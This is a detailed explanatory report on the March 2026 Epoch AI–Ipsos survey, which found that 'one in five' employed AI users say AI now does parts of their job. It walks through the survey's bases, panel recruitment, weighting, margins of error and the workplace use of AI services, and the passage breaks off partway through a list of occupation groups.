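# The April 2026 Epoch AI–Ipsos survey on AI taking over tasks at work: what it asked, what it found and how to read it

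## What the survey reported and who carried it out

In April 2026 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies how AI is developing, and Ipsos, an international polling company, published a survey of how US adults use AI services such as ChatGPT. The most widely repeated result by far was that AI had already taken over part of the work of one in five full-time workers, and that 15% had new tasks because of it. Wilkins reported this in roughly those terms for the news site Futurism in *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work*, but the headline gave the figure as 20% of jobs instead of 20% of workers.

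In the tables that Ipsos (2026) published, 20% of employed people who had used an AI service in the past week said that AI now does parts of their job that they used to do themselves. Of the same group, 15% said that AI had led them to take on tasks in their job that they would otherwise not have done.

Ipsos did not ask either question of employed people who had not used AI that week, so neither percentage is a share of all workers.

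### Epoch AI and Ipsos

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine learning models because they believed the industry had too much hype and too little measurement. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, they founded the organization after the success of a 2022 paper on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model. Much of its work is still measurement, including databases of AI chips and data centers, estimates of training compute, and FrontierMath, a test of how well AI systems do advanced mathematics. Polls are a smaller part of its work. Before its surveys with Ipsos, Epoch AI published *Polling on AI usage* (2025), which drew on the polling firm Blue Rose Research.

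Most of Epoch AI's donated money comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from it totaling about $24.5 million by March 2026, the month of the survey, and another $23.3 million between July and October. Epoch AI also takes on contracts, and it lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It does not lobby, and it describes itself as neutral on whether advancing AI will be good for the world. None of the listed grants or contracts has the polling as its stated purpose.

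Epoch AI's funding of the survey is probably not much reason to doubt the results. An organization that exists to study AI has some reason to like a striking result about AI, but Ipsos collected the answers and published its own count of them. Epoch AI also put the individual responses online, so anyone can check the totals. The problem with the "one in five" figure is who it describes, which has nothing to do with the funding.

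Ipsos, a much older and larger company, started in France in 1975, operates in 90 markets and employs nearly 20,000 people. Its main contribution was the KnowledgePanel, a standing group of people who answer surveys online. Ipsos randomly selects the people it invites, and nobody can join uninvited, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel*, unlike many online polls, which take whoever volunteers. Ipsos also weighted the responses, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matched the population on known traits such as age, education and income.

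The two organizations describe their roles a little differently. Ipsos says it conducted the survey, while Epoch AI's data page for the March survey, *Polling on AI usage* (2026), says Epoch AI conducted it in partnership with Ipsos. In announcing a later joint poll in August, Ipsos wrote that it had run that poll "on behalf of" Epoch AI. The March survey probably had the same arrangement, with Epoch AI as the client and Ipsos in charge of the interviews. Both then analyzed the answers. Epoch AI removed a small number of responses it considered invalid and calculated its own estimates, so there are two sets of published results from the same interviews.

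### From the interviews to the corrected documents

Ipsos dates the interviews to March 3–6, 2026. Epoch AI gives March 3–5, a discrepancy of one day on which nothing turns.

Epoch AI released its report on April 9, and NBC News ran the survey as an exclusive the same day. The summary of findings at the top of Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that AI is replacing existing tasks for 27% of a particular group of respondents and creating new ones for 21%. The figures that spread through press coverage were 20% and 15%.

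Ipsos published its own release, *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), on April 13. It includes the 20% and the 15%, clearly and accurately attributing both to "employed AI users". The release came out four days after the news story, when "one in five workers" was already in circulation.

Ipsos first published both the release and the topline with a wrong date. The topline is the pollster's record of each question's wording, the group that answered it and the overall result. The original release dated the interviews April 3–6, while the original topline had March 3–6 on the cover and April 3–6 in the notes at the back. Later copies of both have the March dates throughout. The cause of the error is unknown, but Epoch AI and Ipsos ran another wave (one round of a repeated survey) on April 3–5, and someone may have copied the dates from it. Epoch AI used that wave in an analysis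 of how many people use the chatbot Claude. Old copies with the April dates are about the same survey, with the same number of interviews and the same 20% and 15% figures.

Epoch AI revised its data page on August 14. It recalculated the confidence intervals, the ranges around each estimate, because the old formula could give small groups a range with a negative lower bound or zero width. It also removed the industry and occupation columns from the file of individual responses, so anyone going beyond the published tables can no longer see what kinds of work the people who answered yes were doing.

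The survey's figures also date from early March, and AI use has grown since then. Epoch AI reported in September that near-daily use rose from 8% of US adults in March to 19% in August. Anyone who cites the survey's figures at the end of the year should give the month they describe.

### Tasks, jobs and bases

Suppose a receptionist at a dental office answers the phone, books appointments, argues with insurers and writes reminder letters to patients. Each of those is a task, and the job is all of them together, along with the salary and the responsibility. If an AI service writes the letters, it has taken over a task, but the receptionist still has the job. The receptionist may spend the free half hour on insurers or start a monthly newsletter that nobody had time for before.

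Ipsos asked respondents whether AI now does parts of their job that they used to do, such as the letters in the dental office. They could answer yes, no or not sure. A receptionist who has handed over one letter a week and a translator who has handed over nearly everything would both say yes. This report calls a yes to this question "task replacement" and a yes to the question about new tasks, such as the dental office's newsletter, "task creation". Epoch AI calls the first task automation and the second task augmentation.

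Only people with a job were asked these questions. Anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still looking for work in March was excluded, so the 20% cannot include lost jobs. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), which covers a separate survey from July, makes a similar point that workers do not necessarily lose their jobs when AI takes over a task.

Economists study tasks because a new technology's effect on wages and employment depends on which kinds of work it performs, according to the earlier research summarized in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). Tasks that the technology does tend to lose value, while tasks that go along with it, and that it can't do, tend to gain value. In the dental office, skill at writing polite letters would be worth less, and skill at getting money out of insurers might be worth more. Whether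 the receptionist ends up better or worse off depends on the mix of tasks in the job. A survey that counts task replacement is therefore relevant to the future of jobs, but yes-or-no answers aren't enough to show how jobs will change.

The same office can show what a base is. The base of a percentage is the group of respondents of which it is a share. Say that five of the ten employees used AI last week, and that the receptionist is the only one of the five who reports task replacement. That is 20% of the employees who used AI. It is also 10% of the staff. Both figures are correct, and both describe one receptionist and some letters. A person who hears "20%" without the base has no way of knowing which of the two it is. (The numbers here are invented for easy arithmetic and are not an estimate of anything in the survey.)

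In the March survey there are four groups to keep apart, and each one lies wholly inside the one above it.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | Everyone in the survey | 2,021 |
| AI users | Adults who reported using at least one AI service in the past week | 1,032 |
| Employed AI users | AI users who have a job | 719 |
| Work users | Employed AI users who used AI mostly for work, or about equally for work and personal purposes | 373 |

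The right-hand column gives unweighted counts of respondents, while the published percentages are weighted. Dividing one row by another therefore gives a figure slightly different from the published one. For example, 373 is 52% of 719, but in the weighted topline 26% used AI mostly for work and 25% split their use about evenly, which adds up to 51%.

The 989 adults in the first row but not the second include people with jobs. The topline does not show how many, so readers cannot convert the 20% into a share of all workers using the topline alone.

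A hurried reader could easily miss that these results cover only employed respondents. Ipsos prints the base, "employed", in square brackets before the question, but it heads the column of results "Total", as it does for results from all 2,021 adults. Only the number in parentheses changes, to 719. The label doesn't mention full-time work. For a later wave, in October, Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) defines employed respondents as those working full time or part time, according to the profile that Ipsos keeps of each panel member.

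With the groups in place, the two pairs of published figures fit side by side.

| Published by | Base | Task replacement | Task creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Employed AI users (719) | 20% | 15% |
| Epoch AI | Work users (373) | 27% | 21% |

The two pairs have different bases.

### What to settle before using the number

A reader who wants to cite or argue from the "one in five" figure first has several things to work out in order, because an early mistake makes the later conclusions unreliable.

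1. Do the people in the survey resemble the population, and how far off could the estimate be by chance? Ipsos gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, but that holds for all 2,021 adults. It is wider for 719 of them and wider again for 373.
2. What did somebody have to do to count as an AI user? The question was about the past week, and a person who had used AI on a single day for one quick task qualified just as much as a person who relied on it from morning to night.
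3. One in five of whom? "Workers", "full-time workers" and "employed AI users" are three different groups, and Ipsos published the 20% for the last of them.
4. Does 20% against 15% mean that AI takes away more work than it adds? The same person could say yes to both questions, and neither one asked how much work was involved.
5. Would people give similar answers about specific tasks, such as analyzing data or keeping records, as they give about "parts of your job"? The July survey asked about ten named tasks and arrived at a "one in five" of its own, which measures something else: work that had previously gone to a coworker or contractor.
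6. Which claims come from the survey, and which did a journalist or a commentator add?
7. Does other evidence on employment, wages and the use of AI at work point the same way? The people in the survey reported on their own tasks in one week of March, and most of what the public wants to know about AI and jobs concerns employers' decisions over several years.

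## Checking who was asked and how precise the figures are

A margin of error is meaningful only if the people surveyed were selected at random. Ipsos publishes enough about its panel for an outsider to largely check whether they were, and the March survey meets this condition fairly well.

### From a postal address to a questionnaire

Every quarter, Ipsos draws a random sample of homes from the US Postal Service's list of delivery addresses. According to its *KnowledgePanel® Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* (2025), Ipsos gives a better chance of selection to some households that are harder to recruit or more likely to drop out, including Hispanic households, households with less education and households with young adults.

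The selected households get an invitation letter, a reminder postcard and another letter. About five weeks after the first mailing, Ipsos phones those that haven't replied if it can match their address to a landline number, according to its *KnowledgePanel® A Methodological Overview*. People can join by mail, by phone or online. If a household has no internet access, Ipsos gives it a tablet and pays for the data plan. This matters in a survey about AI because a panel limited to people already online would leave out those least likely to use it.

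The panel has about 60,000 members. For each survey, Ipsos first weights the whole panel to match US adults and then picks members with a probability proportional to their weight. Suppose young men make up 6% of the panel but 9% of adults. Each of them would then have one and a half times the average chance of an invitation, and the invited group would contain about the right share of young men before anyone had answered a question. (These percentages are invented.)

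People join an opt-in panel themselves, rather than being picked in this way. They sign up on the panel company's website, usually after seeing surveys advertised as a way to earn money, according to AAPOR (2022), the US association of pollsters. This can distort any survey, and probably a survey about new technology more than most. Ipsos cites research from 2011 in which members of opt-in panels were more likely than other people to say that they usually try new products before others do, and people like that have probably tried ChatGPT.

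Ipsos sells the alternative to opt-in samples, so it has a reason to cite such research, but others have found similar problems. Pew Research Center, which runs its own randomly recruited panel, surveyed 29,937 adults in the summer of 2021 through three randomly recruited panels and three opt-in providers. *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Pew Research Center, 2023) found that the opt-in samples were off by about twice as much on average. The studies that Langer Research Associates (2026) reviewed found that weighting doesn't reliably correct this.

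Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that pollsters should stop treating random recruitment as a sign of accuracy in itself. They work for a survey firm that uses both random and non-random samples. Their argument is reasonable, given how few people accept an invitation to join a panel, but random recruitment still seems the better choice for measuring AI use.

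### The Blue Rose survey as a contrast

Epoch AI's earlier survey gives an idea of how much the choice of respondents can matter. Blue Rose Research questioned 5,660 people online between November 25 and December 3, 2025, and weighted the answers to represent registered voters, who make up more than 70% of US citizens according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI does not say where the respondents came from. Blue Rose Research (2026) says it ran surveys the following week "via online web panels", so Epoch AI's respondents were probably members of opt-in panels.

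Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that 59.8% of men and 54.4% of women in that survey had used an AI tool in the past week. In March, the figure for all adults was 50%. ChatGPT use fell from 35% to 31% and Google Gemini use from 24% to 21%. These drops are much more likely to come from the surveys reaching different people than from Americans giving up AI over the winter. One survey represents registered voters and the other all adults, and web panels probably attract more people who like new technology.

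The Blue Rose survey also had almost three times as many respondents, so its margin of error was smaller. A large sample reduces error from chance, but it does not correct for a panel that attracts the wrong mix of people.

### Weighting the answers

After the March interviews, Ipsos weighted the respondents to match US adults on these traits:

- gender within each of four age groups
- race and Hispanic ethnicity
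- education
- census region
- living in a metropolitan area or outside one
- household income
- 2024 vote (Trump, Harris, another candidate, or did not vote)
- party identification, with people who lean toward a party in categories of their own

Ipsos adjusts the weights to match one trait, then the next. Each adjustment slightly upsets the earlier matches, so Ipsos repeats the process until all the traits match, and then trims any extreme weights. The demographic targets come from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey, and the party targets from a separate annual survey. Epoch AI describes the data only as weighted to Census benchmarks, which leaves out the political traits.

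Pollsters worry that political attitudes affect who joins a panel and who answers. Coopersmith, Tyson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the representativity of KnowledgePanel*, tested several ways Ipsos could deal with this, comparing survey results with official statistics on subjects such as housing, health and volunteering. Adding the 2024 vote, or splitting party identification into five categories, did not increase the error by itself, but doing both, as the March survey did, may have. This is a minor concern, because the average error was between 2.14 and 2.40 percentage points for every version tested. Ipsos left both traits out when it weighted the July survey.

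The traits Ipsos used to make the 2,021 respondents resemble US adults did not include employment, occupation or time spent online. Ipsos also did not separately adjust the 719 employed AI users to resemble all employed AI users in the country.

### Calculating the margin

Epoch AI publishes its formulas. The weighted share of people who said yes is the sum of their weights divided by the sum of the weights of everyone in the base:

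$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of respondent $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that person said yes and 0 otherwise. If three respondents have weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and only the third said yes, the unweighted share is 33%, but the weighted share is 1.5 divided by 3, or 50%.

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because the result depends more heavily on a few people. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same precision. For a base of $n$ people, it is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

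$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n)^2}{w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots+w_n^2}$$

For the three respondents it is 9 divided by 3.5, or about 2.6. In the March survey, choosing the right mix of people before the interviews kept the loss tiny. Ipsos gives a design effect of 1.02, so the 2,021 respondents were equivalent to about 1,981 equally weighted ones.

The usual margin of error for a share is then

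$$z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 1.645 for 90%. For 20% of 719 people, 0.2 times 0.8 is 0.16. Dividing by 719 and taking the square root gives 0.0149, or about 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.9 points at 95% confidence, and multiplying by 1.645 gives 2.5 points at 90%. This treats all 719 as equally weighted. If the design effect of 1.02 also holds for this group, it adds only about 0.03 points.

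The 95% confidence range for the "one in five" figure is roughly 17% to 23%. If Ipsos drew many samples in the same way and calculated a range from each, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true share, provided chance were the only source of error.

| Result | Base | Margin at 95% | Margin at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% used AI in the past week | US adults (2,021) | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
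| 20% reported task replacement | Employed AI users (719) | 2.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 27% reported task replacement | Work users (373) | 4.5 points | 3.8 points |

Ipsos's 2.2-point margin comes from the top row. Pollsters usually quote the margin for the whole sample and for a result of 50%, where it is widest. Smaller groups have wider margins, so the range for the 27% is about 22% to 32%, rather than the roughly 25% to 29% that the 2.2 points would give. The gap between the 20% and the 15% needs a separate calculation because the same people answered both questions.

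Epoch AI publishes 90% confidence ranges, while Ipsos's convention is 95%. For the same answers, a 90% range is about 16% narrower than a 95% range. The narrower range doesn't make the survey more precise, and it is more likely to miss the true value.

Epoch AI also uses a different type of range, the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{2n_{\text{eff}}\,\hat{p}+z^2\pm z\sqrt{z^2+4n_{\text{eff}}\,\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}}{2\,(n_{\text{eff}}+z^2)}$$

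The Wilson interval includes every population share within $z$ standard errors of the survey's result, with the standard error calculated from that share. This moves the middle of the range slightly toward 50%. For 20% of 719 people, the Wilson interval at 90% confidence runs from 17.7% to 22.6%, while the usual formula gives 17.5% to 22.5%, so the choice hardly matters.

The choice of formula matters for small groups and rare answers. If one person out of 40 says yes, the usual formula gives a 90% range from about −1.6% to 6.6%, even though a share of people can't be negative. The Wilson interval is 0.6% to 10.5%. If nobody says yes, the usual formula gives a range of zero to zero, which wrongly implies certainty that nobody in the country would say yes. Epoch AI fixed this problem in August.

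### What no margin covers

All of these calculations assume that the people who answered are like the people who didn't. Very few of the people Ipsos invites join the panel. *Who's Left Out?* (Barlas and Thomas, 2021) reports that 40,000 sampled addresses produced 2,019 recruits in one round of recruitment in 2019, or 5%. In another round the rate was 6%.

Barlas and Thomas, who worked for Ipsos, then sent a paid survey under a different brand name to people who had joined and people who hadn't. The two groups were similar in most respects, but 23% of those who hadn't joined spent an hour or less online in a typical week, compared with 12% of those who had. The follow-up probably understates such differences, because only 26% of the people who hadn't joined answered it. Barlas and Thomas consider the bias a minimal concern for the traits they examined. That seems fair for most surveys, but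 internet use is one of the traits that matter most in a survey about AI, and Ipsos did not weight for it.

In the tests by Coopersmith and colleagues, between 68% and 74% of invited members answered within ten days. The March survey was open for only three or four days. Ipsos typically sends email reminders after three days and starts phoning about four days later, so people who rarely check their email had little chance to take part. Both problems probably push the share of AI users up a little. They may also push up the 20%, if people who are online a lot hand over more of their work to AI, but nobody has measured by how much.

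The tests also show roughly how large errors beyond chance can be. With samples of about 1,800 to 2,500 people, chance alone would produce an average error of less than one point. The actual average was more than two points, so much of it must have come from something else, such as who answered or differences between the questions.

Ipsos recruits Spanish speakers for the panel but conducted the March survey only in English. Weighting raised the Hispanic share of the sample to the right level by giving more weight to Hispanic respondents who read English. If Hispanic people who don't read English use AI differently at work, the weights cannot correct for the difference.

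### The AI service that didn't exist

One of the ten AI services named in the March survey was fake. Pollsters add items like this to catch people who tick boxes without reading. Neither the topline nor Epoch AI's data page identifies the fake service, but Epoch AI calls "Clarity AI" fictitious in its analysis of Claude's users. The name goes back to Blue Rose Research's *Broad AI usage questions with June 2025 pulse point* (2025), where "Clarity by Axiom AI" is marked "something fake" in a list of services.

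Shortening the name was a slight mistake, because a real company called Clarity AI sells sustainability data to investors. Some respondents may have chosen it honestly, though probably very few.

Fewer than 0.5% of respondents said they had used Clarity AI, but 25 said they had a subscription to it. Ipsos kept these people in its tables. Epoch AI removed all 25 people who claimed to use or subscribe to the service, so its groups may be slightly smaller than the counts in Ipsos's topline.

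These 25 respondents could not have produced the 20% by themselves, since it represents about 144 of the 719 employed AI users. Even if all 25 were in that group and said yes, removing them would lower the figure to about 17%, and the real effect is almost certainly much smaller. Careless answers are a bigger problem for rare results, such as the 3% of adults who said they had used Claude.

The check also catches only people who happened to choose the fake service, and its results are easy to misread in later waves. Epoch AI originally stated in its documentation for October that no respondent had selected the service. It corrected this on December 1, explaining that Ipsos removes such people before it delivers the data, so Epoch AI would never have seen them.

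### Catching mistakes in the documents

Sample sizes are a good way to catch a wrong date. Epoch AI and Ipsos ran three waves in the spring, with 2,021 respondents on March 3–5, 2,028 on March 13–15 and 1,020 on April 3–5. The first Ipsos release gave the wrong dates, but its sample of 2,021 shows that it covers the early March wave. Ipsos later corrected the dates on the same page without adding a notice, so two people can quote that page correctly and give different dates. The two organizations also differ by one day on when the early March interviews ended, and the sample size can't settle that because both give 2,021.

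Another test is to compare the size of a group from one question to the next. In the topline, 48% of 165 ChatGPT subscribers said they paid monthly, which is about 79 people, and the question on monthly payments went to 78. That is close enough, since the percentage is weighted and the count isn't. The Perplexity figures don't match, with 32 subscribers in one table and 39 in another. The 39 was probably copied from the table just above, which covers Grok's 39 subscribers. The question about yearly payments for Clarity AI also has a label for monthly subscribers. These errors don't affect the questions about work, where the base is 719 both times.

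Copies of Epoch AI's results saved before August 14 show different ranges around the same estimates because Epoch AI has since changed to Wilson intervals, not because of a mistake. Its data page has a dated note about the change, but its analysis of Claude's users still describes the old method as the one used on its polling pages.

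## Establishing what counted as using AI, how much people used it and for what

Ipsos asked only people who had used AI in the past week about their jobs, so all the results about work depend on the survey's first question: "Which of the following AI services have you used in the past week?" The list had ten named services, a box for any other service and a box for not having used one. Anyone who ticked at least one service, named or not, counted as an AI user.

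The topline has no definition of an AI service, so respondents had to go by the names. People generally open ChatGPT on purpose, but they can come across Google Gemini without meaning to, because Google also puts Gemini's summaries above ordinary search results. Someone who googled a pharmacy's opening hours and read the summary could honestly tick Gemini.

"Past week" is also slightly vague. The interviews began on a Tuesday, and respondents could have counted back seven days or thought of the week that ended on Sunday. The ambiguity probably made little difference. For its October survey, Epoch AI changed the wording to "past 7 days" and told respondents at the start that an AI service meant a consumer product such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. It warns that changes like these may affect comparisons with March.

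### Search summaries and built-in features

Some companies bundle AI with products that people already use, so Epoch AI added a follow-up question on how respondents had reached these AI services. Of the Gemini users who answered it, 47% had seen an AI summary at the top of Google's search results, 39% had typed a question into Gemini's own site or app, and 32% had used Gemini inside another Google product, such as Gmail.

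In Ipsos's results, more Copilot users had used it in another Microsoft product, such as Word or Teams (61%), than had used Copilot itself (42%). Among Meta AI users, 55% had used it inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger, and 21% had used it on its own site or app.

People could give more than one answer, so the 47% includes some who also typed questions into Gemini. Between 21% and 47% chose only the summary. All the other answers, including "not sure", add up to 79%, so at most 79% of people gave one of them, and at least 21% did not.

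If those respondents are typical of Gemini users, between 4% and 10% of US adults used Gemini that week only by reading a summary in Google Search. Many of them had probably also used another AI tool, such as ChatGPT, and would have counted as AI users anyway. A stricter definition would therefore lower the 50% by at most ten points, and probably by only a few.

The Gemini users who answered the follow-up question may not be typical, though, because not every Gemini user was asked it. About 420 people (21% of 2,021 respondents) ticked Gemini, but the topline has answers from only 264. The gap is smaller for Copilot (184 answers from about 220 users) and Meta AI (132 from about 160), and Perplexity has no gap. This would make sense if each person answered for only one service and the less-used services took priority, but neither Ipsos nor Epoch AI mentions such a rule. If there was one, the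 47% mostly describes people who used Gemini and none of the other bundled services, and they may be lighter users than most.

The question also seems to miss many people who read these summaries. In a February survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 60% of adults said they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results. In March, only about 10% of adults ticked Gemini and then reported seeing one. Pew's figure should be higher because it asked about any search engine and set no time limit, but a gap this wide suggests that most people who read a summary don't think of it as using an AI service.

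Counting people who read AI search summaries as AI users seems reasonable for measuring how many people see AI output, but it is less helpful for studying work. Employed people whose only contact with AI was a search summary still got the questions about AI at work, and they had little reason to report that AI had replaced any of their tasks.

### Which services people used

ChatGPT was the most used service, at 31% of adults, followed by Gemini at 21%, Copilot at 11%, Meta AI at 8%, Grok at 5%, Claude at 3% and Perplexity at 2%. Character.AI and DeepSeek had 1% each, and 2% of adults had used a service that wasn't on the list. The shares add up to 85%, but only 50% of adults had used any AI service, so the average user selected about 1.7 services.

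The users of these services differ a lot in income. Epoch AI combined the early March survey with two more waves from the following month to get enough people for a comparison. About 80% of Claude's weekly users lived in households earning at least $100,000, compared with 64% of Copilot's, 60% of ChatGPT's, 37% of Meta AI's and 50% of all US adults. Results for AI users as a whole mostly reflect ChatGPT and Gemini users, who are somewhat better off than average.

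The smaller services are hard to track from one wave to the next. Claude's share went from 3.0% in early March to 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April, which Epoch AI reports as a statistically significant rise. The evidence for the rise is weak because the result only just passes the usual threshold, and Epoch AI notes that it would not pass after correcting for testing all ten services.

### How much people used AI

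Ipsos asked AI users how many days in the last week they had used an AI service, and how much they had used it on the day they used it most. Since AI users were half of all adults, halving each percentage gives the approximate share of all adults.

| Answer | Share of AI users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI on one day | 34% | 17% |
| Used AI on two to five days | 49% | 25% |
| Used AI on six or seven days | 16% | 8% |
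| On the busiest day, did one or two quick tasks | 62% | 31% |
| On the busiest day, used AI multiple times | 32% | 16% |
| On the busiest day, used AI repeatedly or relied on it heavily | 6% | 3% |

In early March, 50% of US adults had not used AI that week or had skipped the question. Another 31% had used it for no more than a quick task or two on any day. Sixteen percent had used it several times on their busiest day, and 3% had used it repeatedly or relied on it heavily.

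It is therefore true that half of adults used AI, but that figure includes anyone who used it in a week, and most of them used it lightly. Only 3% of adults used it for anything close to all day, and that estimate comes from about 62 respondents.

Ipsos's press release makes AI use look heavier than this. Its subheading refers to "high AI engagement", and it reports that 65% of AI users had used AI on more than one day. That figure is correct, but the release leaves out the question about the busiest day. Since 16% of AI users used AI nearly every day and only 6% used it heavily even on their busiest day, most near-daily users were not heavy users.

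The answer options about the busiest day mainly describe how often people turned to AI, so none would fit someone well who gave an AI system a single instruction and got back a finished program an hour later. Such use was probably rare among the general public in March, but the problem will grow as people hand over longer tasks.

Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (2026) reports that near-daily use rose from 8% in March, the figure in the table, to 19% by August.

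### What people used it for

The questions about types of use began with "Have you ever", so they cover any past use, not just use in the past week. For example, someone who had looked up a bus timetable with Gemini that week and had made one picture with ChatGPT in 2024 would say yes to creating images.

| Type of use | AI users who had ever done it |
|---|---|
| Looking up information or getting recommendations | 80% |
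| Writing or editing text | 59% |
| Advice or learning | 55% |
| Brainstorming or generating ideas | 53% |
| Creating or editing images | 44% |
| Summarizing or analyzing a long document or webpage | 41% |
| Technical work, such as math, data analysis or programming | 37% |
| Personal reflection or chatting for fun | 26% |
| Friendship or companionship | 10% |

Ipsos put these questions only to people who had used AI that week, and some of the others had surely used it before. Half of each figure is therefore a minimum for the share of all adults who have ever used AI in that way. For example, at least 40% of adults had used AI to look something up, and at least 5% had used it for friendship or companionship.

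The answers look plausible next to Pew Research Center's. In February, 86% of chatbot users told Pew they use chatbots to search for information, and 8% said they use them for companionship. Pew also asked about medical advice (42%) and emotional support or advice (20%), which Ipsos didn't list separately.

None of the nine types is limited to people's jobs. Writing could mean a sales report or a birthday poem, and technical work could mean a child's homework. The 37% for technical work is therefore not the share of people who use AI to program or analyze data in their jobs.

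Ipsos also asked how people had ever interacted with an AI service. Three quarters (75%) had typed a question or prompt, 48% had used AI to search the web, 42% had generated an image and 41% had uploaded a file for it to analyze. Fewer had used AI inside another app (27%) or had a voice conversation with it (15%). Oddly, a quarter of AI users had apparently never typed a question. Some of them may have encountered AI only in search results or built-in features, and others probably didn't tick every box that applied.

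At the bottom of the list, 9% of AI users (about 93 people) had used a system that "autonomously completed tasks", with "autonomous AI agent" as the example. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as finding a flight and booking it, without a person directing each one.

This figure is easy to misreport because, unlike the headline figures, it covers all AI users, including those without a job, and any time in the past. It is not the share of workers who use agents, or even the share of AI users who used one that week. The question gave no product names, so some respondents may have counted an ordinary chatbot that did a web search as an agent, while others may have used an agent without knowing the term. The figure still seems fine as a rough sign that few members of the public had tried agents by March.

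### Work and personal use

The 719 employed AI users were asked to choose the answer that best described their use in the past week. 46% had used AI mostly for personal purposes, 26% mostly for work, and 25% about equally for both. The rest were not sure or skipped the question.

The 26% and the 25% add up to 51%, the share whose use of AI was at least half for work. Epoch AI's report describes the figure correctly, but Ipsos's description, using AI "at least partly for work purposes", is slightly wrong. An employee who planned a holiday with ChatGPT over several evenings and had it fix one work email would have chosen "mostly for personal stuff", despite having used it partly for work. The share who had used AI for work at all must therefore be higher than 51%, but the March survey can't show by how much.

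Another survey suggests that many people are in this position. Edison Research at SSRS (2026), part of a US polling company, surveys about 1,000 adults twice a month and asks about personal and business use separately. According to PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026), 47% of adults had used AI for personal purposes in a week of February and 26% for business, while 52% had used it at all. If everyone who had used AI reported a purpose, 5% had used it only for business and 21% had used it for both. So about four in five people who used AI for business also used it for personal purposes that week.

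In the Ipsos survey, people who used AI both for work and for themselves had to decide which use was larger. The 373 work users are about 18% of all respondents, well below the 26% of adults who reported business use to Edison Research at SSRS. Part of the difference is probably due to people who used AI for work but used it more for themselves.

### Who pays for AI at work

Ipsos asked the 373 work users whether their employer paid for or provided the AI service they used for work. Of these, 33% said yes, 11% used both an employer's service and a personal one, and 50% used their own subscription or none. Most of the rest weren't sure.

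Ipsos put paid and free personal accounts in one answer, so the 50% would include both a consultant who pays for ChatGPT every month and a teacher with a free account. The figure shows that people did a lot of their AI work with tools their employer hadn't provided, but not how much of it they paid for themselves.

The survey also asked all 2,021 adults which paid subscriptions they had access to. Copilot was the most common. Ten percent of adults had it through an employer or school and 5% paid for it themselves, compared with 3% and 4% for ChatGPT. Epoch AI thinks Copilot probably led because the question counted it as part of Microsoft 365, the package that includes Word and Excel.

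When Ipsos asked subscribers whether the billing was monthly or annual, 55% of Copilot subscribers and 28% of ChatGPT subscribers weren't sure. Some of this uncertainty is natural, since an employee has no reason to know how the company pays Microsoft. Still, it makes the answers about payment probably less reliable than the answers about use.

### Whether a subscription leads to more work use

Epoch AI found that employed AI users with paid access were more likely than those on free plans to use AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes. The share who did so was 38% among those on free plans, 58% among those who paid for their own subscription and 76% among those with a subscription from their employer.

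Epoch AI gives two possible explanations and doesn't choose between them. One is that companies buy subscriptions, and their employees start using AI for work because they have access. The other is that workers start with free accounts, run into the limits, and then either pay for a subscription or ask their employer to.

Other results from the survey bear on the first explanation, because they show that providing a tool isn't enough to get everyone to use it. Although 15% of adults had access to a paid Copilot subscription, only 11% had used Copilot in the past week, so at least 4% had paid access and didn't use it that week. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a similar gap. In August, 49% of US employees said that their organization had integrated AI, while 32% used AI at work a few times a week or more.

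Epoch AI calculated the 76% only among people who had used AI that week, so it excludes an employee who had a Copilot subscription from work but never opened Copilot or any other AI service. Among all employees with a subscription from their employer, the share using AI largely for work must be lower than 76%.

Gallup calls support from managers the strongest driver of AI use. In organizations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports it are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently. This fits the idea that employers drive use, but it is only a correlation. Managers may be more supportive in teams where AI was already proving useful.

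The second explanation only works if people run into the limits of their plans fairly often, and they do. In the Ipsos survey, 34% of AI users said they had to wait before sending more messages at least once or twice a month, and 39% said they got prompts to upgrade to a paid plan that often. These results cover all AI users, though, and the topline doesn't separate people who reached a limit while working from those who reached one during personal use.

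A third possibility, which Epoch AI's report doesn't discuss, is that a person's job affects both whether their employer provides an AI subscription and how much they use AI for work. An accountant is more likely than a roofer to get a subscription from an employer, and would probably use AI for work more even without one. Gallup's results by industry fit this explanation. In August, 44% of employees in technology and 29% in finance used AI daily, compared with between 8% and 17% in seven other industries. The type of job probably explains a good part of the difference between 38% and 76%.

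Epoch AI later used its July survey of employed adults to look at who pays for AI in different occupations. The analysis covered 469 people who had used AI at least partly for work in the past seven days. For each service they used for work, they reported whether they mostly used a free plan, a subscription from their employer, one they paid for themselves, or both kinds of subscription. Unlike the March question about work, this one separates free users from people who pay for themselves. Epoch AI counted everyone who answered "both" as having a subscription from their employer.

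It divided the workers into five groups:

- computer, engineering and science
- management, business and arts, which also includes teachers, lawyers, doctors and nurses
- sales and office
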